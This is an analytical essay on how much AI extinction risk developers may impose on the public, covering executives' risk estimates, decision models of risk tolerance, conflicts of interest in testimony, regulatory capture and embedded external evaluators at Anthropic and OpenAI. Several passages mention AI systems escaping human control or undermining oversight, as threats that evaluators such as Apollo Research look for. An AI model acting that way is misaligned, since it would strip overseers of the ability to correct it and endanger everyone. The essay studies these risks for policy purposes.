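Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one of the best-known estimates of AI risk on stage in September 2025. Asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he gave a 25 percent chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that it would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His 25 percent could include outcomes that people survive. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has given estimates as high as 20 percent.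 After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control.

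Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has been less consistent. Four advocacy groups suing the largest developers quote several of his early statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The groups also quote his remark from the same year that AI would probably end the world but "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. That remark sounds at least half joking, and the plaintiffs had a strong incentive to pick the most alarming quotations.

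When an interviewer asked Altman in September 2026 about a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, he called such a risk unacceptable but didn't know how anyone could make the estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Other companies also avoid giving a number. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk is, Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

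These are risk estimates for AI as a whole, so they don't directly reveal anyone's risk appetite. Amodei could believe the risk is 25 percent and that Anthropic's work reduces it. Altman's answer rules out accepting a 10 percent risk but is consistent with accepting 1 percent, or one in a million. Developers have some limits. According to a Chinese summary of another Altman interview, 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, OpenAI held back a model, Astra 6.1, because it failed the company's safety standards.

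### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed a much stricter limit. He gave a deposition on 2 December 2025 as an expert witness for Musk, who had sued Altman over OpenAI's change into a profit-making company. In the exchange about extinction quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell argued that the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from things like asteroids, and that the level humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In his view, nothing the chief executives and other experts have said suggests that the real risk is anywhere near that low.

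Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, a million times Russell's limit. Across 8 billion people, Russell's limit allows 80 expected deaths a year. It is 100 times stricter than the individual risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable, and ten times stricter than the level at which Britain's nuclear inspectors stop examining accidents with 100 or more deaths. That tenfold difference seems modest for an event that would kill everyone.

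The standard's weakness is its reliance on an analogy with asteroids. People live with the risk from asteroids because they can do little about it, and they gain nothing from it. They might accept more risk from a technology that could cure diseases. Russell's figure is meant to be the risk the human race would accept, and a comparison with asteroids can't establish that. But the exact number matters little for this dispute. Even if people would tolerate 1 in 10,000 a year, 10,000 times as much as Russell thinks, Hubinger's estimate would still be 100 times too high.

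The trial didn't test the argument either. The judge barred Russell from discussing extinction scenarios in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

### Why sharing the danger does not align incentives

People sometimes argue that the public can trust developers on extinction because developers would die too. This overlooks what they stand to gain.

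Suppose a project has a probability *p* of killing everyone. If it succeeds, a person gains *G*, and if it fails, they lose *L*, which is everything they value about the rest of their life. On average, the project benefits this person as long as

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*

Rearranging this gives the highest probability of disaster they should accept:

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A developer and an ordinary citizen might value their lives equally, so that *L* is 9,900 for both. If the developer expects wealth, influence and a place in history from success, and puts *G* at 3,300, the developer should accept a risk of up to 3,300/13,200, or 25 percent. If the citizen expects somewhat cheaper services and better medicine, and puts *G* at 100, the limit is 100/10,000, or 1 percent. The developer will accept 25 times as much risk, even though both face the same death and agree on every fact.

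(The formula also shows how demanding Russell's standard is. A one-off risk of 1 in 100 million would be the most a person should accept only if their loss were about 100 million times their gain. Someone thinking only about their own life would rarely be that strict, so the standard makes more sense for people who give great weight to future generations or to the wrong of imposing the risk.)

Developers wouldn't bear most of the loss from a disaster short of extinction. At $10 million per death, a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. Axios reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a project would earn them $1 trillion, they should accept a risk of up to 1 in 3 when they can lose only $2 trillion, but only 1 in 11 if they had to pay for all the damage.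 Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### How developers differ from the public

Nobody seems to have measured *G* and *L* for the people who run frontier companies, so the difference in the example is an inference. It has some support from a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, in which 76 percent of American AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of adults. Most of those experts don't work for frontier developers, but people who do probably have at least as much to gain.

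Control is also concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

Developers can gain things other than money from building AI, and those may matter more to them. Altman, for example, has no direct stake in OpenAI. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens suggests that some developers value witnessing or taking part in the creation of advanced AI, even if it ends badly. His remark is weak evidence even about him, let alone the industry, but most of the public probably doesn't want to see advanced AI enough to risk dying for it.

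Founders also tend to be optimists. In a 1988 study of nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, 81 percent put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Most of them ran small businesses, so applying the result to AI companies is again an inference.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

People with identical stakes can accept very different risks, depending on how much they value becoming richer. The economist Charles Jones calculated the size of this effect in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run AI before switching it off for good.

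Jones assumes a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. Running AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent, which is worth 0.1 of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth six times a year's consumption, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

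How soon this happens depends on a number that economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. With a higher γ, each doubling adds less than the last, so people are more averse to gambling what they have. The results are:

| γ | Years of running AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
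|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

A seemingly technical assumption about the value of money, the choice of γ, changes the acceptable risk from 1 in 3 when γ is 1 to about 1 in 40 when it is 2. If γ is 1, wealth can improve people's lives without limit, so a rich enough future could justify almost any risk. The benefit is limited if γ is 2, and on Jones's figures even infinite consumption would add only a sixth to the value of being alive. The most risk anyone should take for it is therefore 1/(1 + 6), or about 14 percent.

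The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2 percent, the expected loss in the first year would be 0.12, more than the gain of 0.1, so society should never switch AI on, even with a γ of 1.

The model is very simple. It gives no value to future generations, though doing so would lower the acceptable risk, and nobody knows whether 10 percent growth or a 1 percent annual risk is realistic. But it shows that no technical fact about AI determines how much risk is worth taking. Economists' estimates of γ vary, and many are above 1. A developer who behaves as if γ were 1 is making a choice that most people might reject if asked.

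### Optimists and the unilateralist's curse

Even if developers had the same values as everyone else, they would still tend to underestimate the risk of a dangerous technology, because people who think it is less risky are more willing to build it. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and 100 qualified people make honest estimates spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. If only those with estimates below 5 percent are willing to build, the builders' average estimate will be 2.5 percent, a quarter of the true risk.

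The leaders' public estimates of 10 to 25 percent don't fit this simple picture, because they are higher than many outside experts' estimates. If these leaders are self-selected, it is probably for something else, such as high hopes for the benefits or confidence that they can handle the danger better than anyone else. Worried employees can also leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI. Each departure like this leaves a company's remaining staff somewhat less worried on average.

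Competition makes the problem worse because a single mistaken company can put everyone at risk. Suppose five companies independently assess a dangerous project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and argued that people in this position should defer to the group instead of acting on their own judgement. If the project needed approval from three of the five companies, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall to about 0.9 percent.

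The 41 percent figure holds only if the companies' errors are independent. Frontier developers use similar tests and hire from the same small pool of people, so they will often be wrong about the same things. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that someone goes ahead would be only 10 percent, but voting would not reduce it. The curse also applies to vetoes. If each company could veto a safe project and had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the group would block it 41 percent of the time. This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but AI companies have the opposite problem, because any one of them can proceed alone.

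### "Rivals would build it anyway"

Developers probably rely most on the defence that a careful company can make everyone safer by joining the race, even though it is helping to build the dangerous technology. This would be true if, for example, rivals alone would create a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the company's safety research would reduce it to 18 percent. But if the company's entry makes rivals hurry and the chance rises to 22 percent, it has increased the risk by as much as it hoped to reduce it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the company, and its leaders have strong incentives to believe that it made everyone safer.

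Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell thinks each leading chief executive wants to disarm, but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and be out of a job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it automates AI research. That is both a commercial and a safety reason to continue, and outsiders can't easily tell which one drives the decision.

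Companies do seem to have some room to act alone. Altman said in the October interview that OpenAI had paused training several times to let safety research catch up. He also told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that defying investors to pause or stop would be no problem. But companies give up much less by pausing briefly than by leaving the race, so the pauses don't refute Russell.

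Even where the defence succeeds, it shows only that the company is right to join the race, not that the remaining 18 percent risk is tolerable. All five companies in a race could truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, even though together they create the entire risk. A government that can stop all of them can't use that excuse, though it has a similar one if it can't restrain companies abroad. A developer who sincerely believes this defence should also want a binding limit on everyone, since the limit would remove the developer's only reason for taking the risk.

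### "Users consent by using it"

Someone who uses a chatbot may accept the risk that it gives bad advice. It is much harder to argue that they have accepted a risk of extinction for themselves, let alone for their neighbours. Even if a billion users had agreed to that risk, about 7 billion other people would not have. Those people include children, who would also die in a catastrophe but aren't allowed to use Anthropic's Claude app.

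Using AI also reveals very little about whether a person thinks the risk is worth taking. A customer who cancels a subscription gives up all of its benefits and reduces the danger by almost nothing, so a person who would vote to stop AI development could sensibly keep using it, just as someone who wants a carbon tax may still drive to work. Nobody can opt out of the danger by refusing to use AI, and the ability to opt out is normally what makes a customer's choice meaningful.

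The investors who buy Anthropic's shares come closest to giving informed consent, because they can read about the risks and choose not to buy. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing.

### "AI will save lives"

This is the most serious defence, because it justifies a risk to lives by the lives AI could save. Jones found that people would accept much larger risks if AI also reduced mortality, even when they cared little about getting richer.

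In the earlier formula, someone with 40 years left to live, whose life AI would extend by 20 years, has a *G* of 20 and an *L* of 40. If they care only about their own years of life, they should accept a risk of extinction of up to 33 percent (20/60). The same extension would justify a risk of up to 71 percent (20/28) for an 80-year-old with eight years left, and up to 20 percent (20/100) for a child with 80 years left. Many old people would reject such a high risk for the sake of their grandchildren, but members of the public could still reasonably disagree with each other as much as they disagree with developers.

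However, the choice is usually between building AI now and building it later, rather than never. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is 0.25 percent of the 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. For a developer who puts that chance at 10 percent, a year of extra safety work would only need to remove a fortieth of the danger. It is uncertain whether the work would achieve that, and a delay without useful work would not. But developers who cite the lives AI could save need to explain why they think a year of safety work would achieve less than this.

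The benefits are a good reason for the public to accept some risk. They don't show that a developer may accept it for them.

### "Governments have not objected"

In most countries, companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a developer that follows the law can say it has broken no rule. A stronger defence is that legislators in Europe, California and New York debated catastrophic AI risk at length and decided not to set a limit, and that voters who dislike that decision can elect someone else.

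But those legislators voted on disclosure and company procedures, not on whether the benefits are worth a 10 percent chance of extinction, or any other chance. Some officials have also objected. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the New York City Council held its hearing to consider a package of AI bills. Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. If Russell is right, governments have failed to decide, and developers can't treat their silence as permission.

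A defence based on silence is also weaker when the companies influence how much governments know and which laws governments are willing to pass. Altman, at least, doesn't seem to rely on this defence, since he said in the October interview that the political process should set the limits of acceptable risk, not technology companies on their own.

### Transparency and authorisation

Developers have published a great deal about the dangers of their work, in safety frameworks, interviews and now a prospectus. Disclosure alone doesn't give them authority over other people or make them accountable to those their decisions affect. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should think and behave. Abiri praises the document's seriousness and openness but argues that transparency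 "is not the same as democratic authorization".

Abiri's argument was about a model's values, but it seems to apply at least as well to risk tolerance. A published risk threshold would help outsiders criticise a developer and would be a big improvement on the present frameworks. But the developer would still set the threshold, and the people living under it could not change it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and a model trained on them showed less bias and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Principles for a chatbot are easier to discuss than a probability of extinction, and 1,000 Americans can't speak for the world,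 so the experiment is only modest evidence that the public would choose a different risk threshold. It does show that a thoughtful company can't safely assume its choices match the public's.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, which for a risk of extinction means everyone. This gives its directors a legal reason to consider the public that an ordinary company's directors may not have. But the directors decide what the public's interests are and how much weight to give them, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty.

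## Conflicts of interest in testimony about AI risk

Legislators who want an estimate of AI risk mostly have to ask people who stand to gain or lose from the answer. The engineers who know a model best often own shares in the company that built it. Many academics who study AI have worked with the industry or taken its money, and many of the people who warn about AI work for organisations that exist to reduce its risks. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few knowledgeable witnesses, so legislators need a way to decide how far to believe witnesses who have one.

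### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to give impartial judgement and a private interest that could influence it. The conflict exists whether or not the interest affects what they say. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company and tells a committee that the company's model is safe has a conflict even if the engineer is sincere and right.

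Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement, and people with nothing to gain can have it too. Dishonesty means saying what one doesn't believe. Holding a view is not in itself a conflict of interest, bias or dishonesty. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI could kill everyone may be mistaken, but reaching conclusions is part of an expert's job. The researcher has a conflict only if something else, such as a salary, depends on keeping that view.

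A witness's stake in the decision is a reason for caution about the witness's risk estimate. Citizens who would die in a catastrophe also have a very large stake, but they don't have a conflict of interest, because nobody is relying on them for impartial advice. Their stake is a good reason to give them a say in how much risk to tolerate.

### The interests on each side

Equity and revenue give developers a reason to play down risks that might lead to costly rules or frighten customers. The amounts are large. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic has since had what *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) calls a blockbuster stock market listing.

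But developers can also gain from exaggerating the risk. A company that says its product might escape human control also implies that the product is extremely capable, which may attract investors. If alarm leads to expensive rules, a rich company can afford them more easily than a small rival.

People who warn about AI also have interests. A safety group that concluded the danger was small would have trouble justifying another grant. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so some of the money for safety research is connected to an AI developer.

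People and companies in the AI industry fund both sides of the political debate over AI regulation. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

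### Who testifies and who pays

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's best-known hearings on AI risk, the "Oversight of AI" series of 2023 and 2024. Five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings worked for technology companies: OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. The study classifies two of the other four, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as belonging to both academia and the technology industry. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified at a later hearing on insiders' perspectives. Nine people are a small sample, and the committee had good reason to question the companies, but senators heard from few technical experts with no industry ties.

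Ties to industry are also common in published research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The study doesn't treat every conflict as a fault, since companies often provide data and computing power that universities can't afford. It cites evidence from other fields that industry funding is associated with more research output up to a point, after which the benefit disappears.

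Readers can allow for conflicts of interest only if they know about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article by 17 researchers calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of them had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect. The critique adds that people who benefit from inaction have a reason to stress scientific controversy and ask for more research, as tobacco companies did. This comparison doesn't prove anything about the five researchers, who may well have believed what they wrote. Still, a legislator would probably have read the article differently knowing about their affiliations.

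Companies influence the rules in less visible ways too. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These counts reflect informed opinion and don't measure how much influence companies have. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals.

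*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to regulators, cites older research in which Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tried to measure commenters' influence. They compared nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes agencies then made. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other groups wanted, though businesses may simply have sent better evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies.

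### How far testimony should move a legislator

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from a new model is high. An executive of the company that built the model testifies. Given what the company has to gain, the executive would say "safe" 80 percent of the time if the risk were high and 90 percent of the time if it were low.

In 1,000 such hearings, the risk would be high in 100, and the executive would say "safe" in 80 of those. The risk would be low in the other 900, and the executive would say "safe" in 810 of those. Of the 890 hearings in which a legislator hears "safe", 80 would involve a high risk, or about 9 percent. The reassurance therefore lowers the estimated chance of a high risk only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

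A warning is more informative. The executive warns the legislator in 20 of the high-risk hearings and 90 of the low-risk ones, so a warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 20/110, or 18 percent. But suppose the company sometimes has strategic reasons to warn, such as wanting rules that would hurt its rivals, and these make a warning 18 percent likely when the risk is low. False alarms would then rise from 90 to 162, and a warning should raise the estimate only to 20/182, or 11 percent.

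A witness with nothing to gain might still make mistakes. The last row of the table is for such a witness, who is assumed to miss a high risk 20 percent of the time and give a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

| Witness | "Safe" if risk is high | "Safe" if risk is low | Estimate after "safe" | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| Interested, with strategic reasons to warn | 80% | 82% | 9.8% | 11% |
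| Disinterested | 20% | 90% | 2.4% | 47% |

A conflict of interest makes testimony less informative, but it doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite conclusion. Someone who becomes more worried after hearing an executive call a model safe has made a mistake, provided the executive is more likely to say this when the model is safe than when it isn't. No legislator will know the real probabilities, but it is still useful to ask how likely the witness would have been to say the same thing if the truth were different.

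### California's SB 1047

It is often hard to tell which position on regulation serves a company's interests. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk among the bill's supporters, and Meta and Google among its opponents. It also wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 to oppose it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

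Three of the biggest developers opposed this bill, which most large developers should have supported if they wanted to use regulation against start-ups. Their opposition is weak evidence that the bill was bad, since companies usually oppose rules that cost them money. Meta had a further reason to oppose it, because it let anyone download its models and feared being held responsible for what other people did with them.

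Anthropic's support looks more informative, since the bill would have imposed costs on Anthropic too. However, the company already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so it would have had to change less than some rivals. It had also asked for amendments that weakened the bill, and even then it said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Academics on both sides had commercial interests. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who opposed the bill, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation helped write the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety. He gave up his shares after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company customers.

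Self-interest could explain each of these positions, and it probably could have done so if the sides had been reversed. An explanation that fits every possible position can't help a legislator decide who is right, so the arguments about what the bill would do were a better guide.

### Are calls for regulation regulatory capture?

In autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier developers asked governments to help slow AI development. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and similar requirements are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb but start-ups and businesses that build small custom models can't.

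The arithmetic behind this is sound. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would equal 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. A legislature can solve much of the problem by exempting small companies, as California did in SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

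The developers argue that legislation is needed because voluntary restraint doesn't bind everyone. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Sacks had already rejected this reasoning in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and said that product liability, rather than an approval process, should discipline them. But an agreement between the two companies wouldn't stop others from catching up, and without such an exemption, competitors who agree to hold back products take a legal risk. Liability also works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

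Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies that might have to pay to comply with new rules. His testimony therefore needs discounting by the same standard that makes Amodei's suspect.

Several critics think AI companies have too much influence but still want strict rules. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company may lose less from a slowdown than its competitors. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) also calls for regulation that isn't left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

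Capture also doesn't require bad faith. Amodei could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still propose the regulation that suits Anthropic best. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not be corrupt, and that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones.

A legislator should therefore judge the warning separately from the proposed remedy. The number of companies giving the warning is weaker evidence than it seems. If three witnesses like the interested one in the first row of the table gave independent warnings, the legislator's estimate should rise from 10 to 47 percent. If the second and third were only following the first, it should rise only to 18 percent. VandeHei and Allen report that the leading laboratories made their latest statements within hours of each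 other, so their warnings were probably not independent.

Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its concern about risk than statements. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That would be a large sacrifice to support a false alarm, although a company might still accept it if it helped bring about rules that protected the company for years.

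A legislator can ask who would bear the costs of a proposed remedy and who would write the standards. A company's position looks more like regulatory capture if it supports an audit requirement but opposes any limit on the risk it may impose than if it accepts a limit that might stop its own next model. A proposal that benefits its author may still be good policy, and a legislature can amend it.

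### Disclosure by witnesses

The simplest remedy is to require witnesses to disclose their interests. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are directors, officers or advisers of an organisation with an interest in that subject. A professor could comply without mentioning that they own shares in an AI company or that their laboratory relies on its grants, and a safety researcher could comply without mentioning a philanthropic funder. The Senate, which held the "Oversight of AI" hearings, has no equivalent chamber-wide rule.

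Informal questions can also produce incomplete answers. At the first of those hearings, Sam Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI. He later acknowledged that he had held small indirect stakes through investment funds. These were probably too small to affect his testimony, but a standard form asking about direct and indirect holdings would have revealed them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) finds that some scientists declare past funding, special access to data and collaboration with companies, while others do not. It suggests that journals prompt authors to disclose these ties several times during publication, and that journalists routinely ask scientists about industry support. Committees could ask witnesses the same questions, and should also ask about free computing power, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than a grant.

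Even complete disclosure may not correct for a conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Testimony to a legislature differs from estimating the value of coins, and other witnesses can contradict an interested one, but legislators shouldn't assume that disclosure removes the effect of a conflict.

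### Whistleblowers and independent money

Employees can reveal what a company's official witnesses leave out, but they often risk their jobs, and sometimes their equity, by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. SB 53 now bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic risk, but its main protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might not be covered.

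When someone gives up money to warn about a risk, that is strong evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose each of a company's 2,000 employees has a 0.05 percent chance of resigning in protest if the risk is low and a 0.5 percent chance if it is high. A legislator should expect about one resignation in the first case and about ten in the second, so a single resignation is little evidence of danger. Specific evidence that others can check is more useful than a count of resignations, and protecting employees makes it easier to obtain.

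Independent funding would let more experts study AI without depending on developers. Private donors can provide some of it, but they have views about AI and sometimes investments in it. Governments could pay from general taxation or a levy on developers. A public body would choose the researchers, so companies paying the levy could not pick their own critics, but officials who wanted a domestic AI industry to succeed would also have a conflict of interest.

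### Embedded evaluators

In October and November 2026, two developers tried another approach by letting outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

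METR had already spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, a speedup that could lead to systems that improve faster than anyone can check them. Its findings, published on 5 November, show how much the limits on publication matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with staff and a review of internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

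METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The reason is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it, and they have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

The arrangement still revealed things that Anthropic's own reports had not. The company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might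 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published that disagreement.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. The company has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which answers part of this criticism, but it still has a reason to be tactful if it hopes to be invited back.

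OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot doesn't provide this. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they may see more than the agreed material, and can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

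Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's terms, under which OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

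Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

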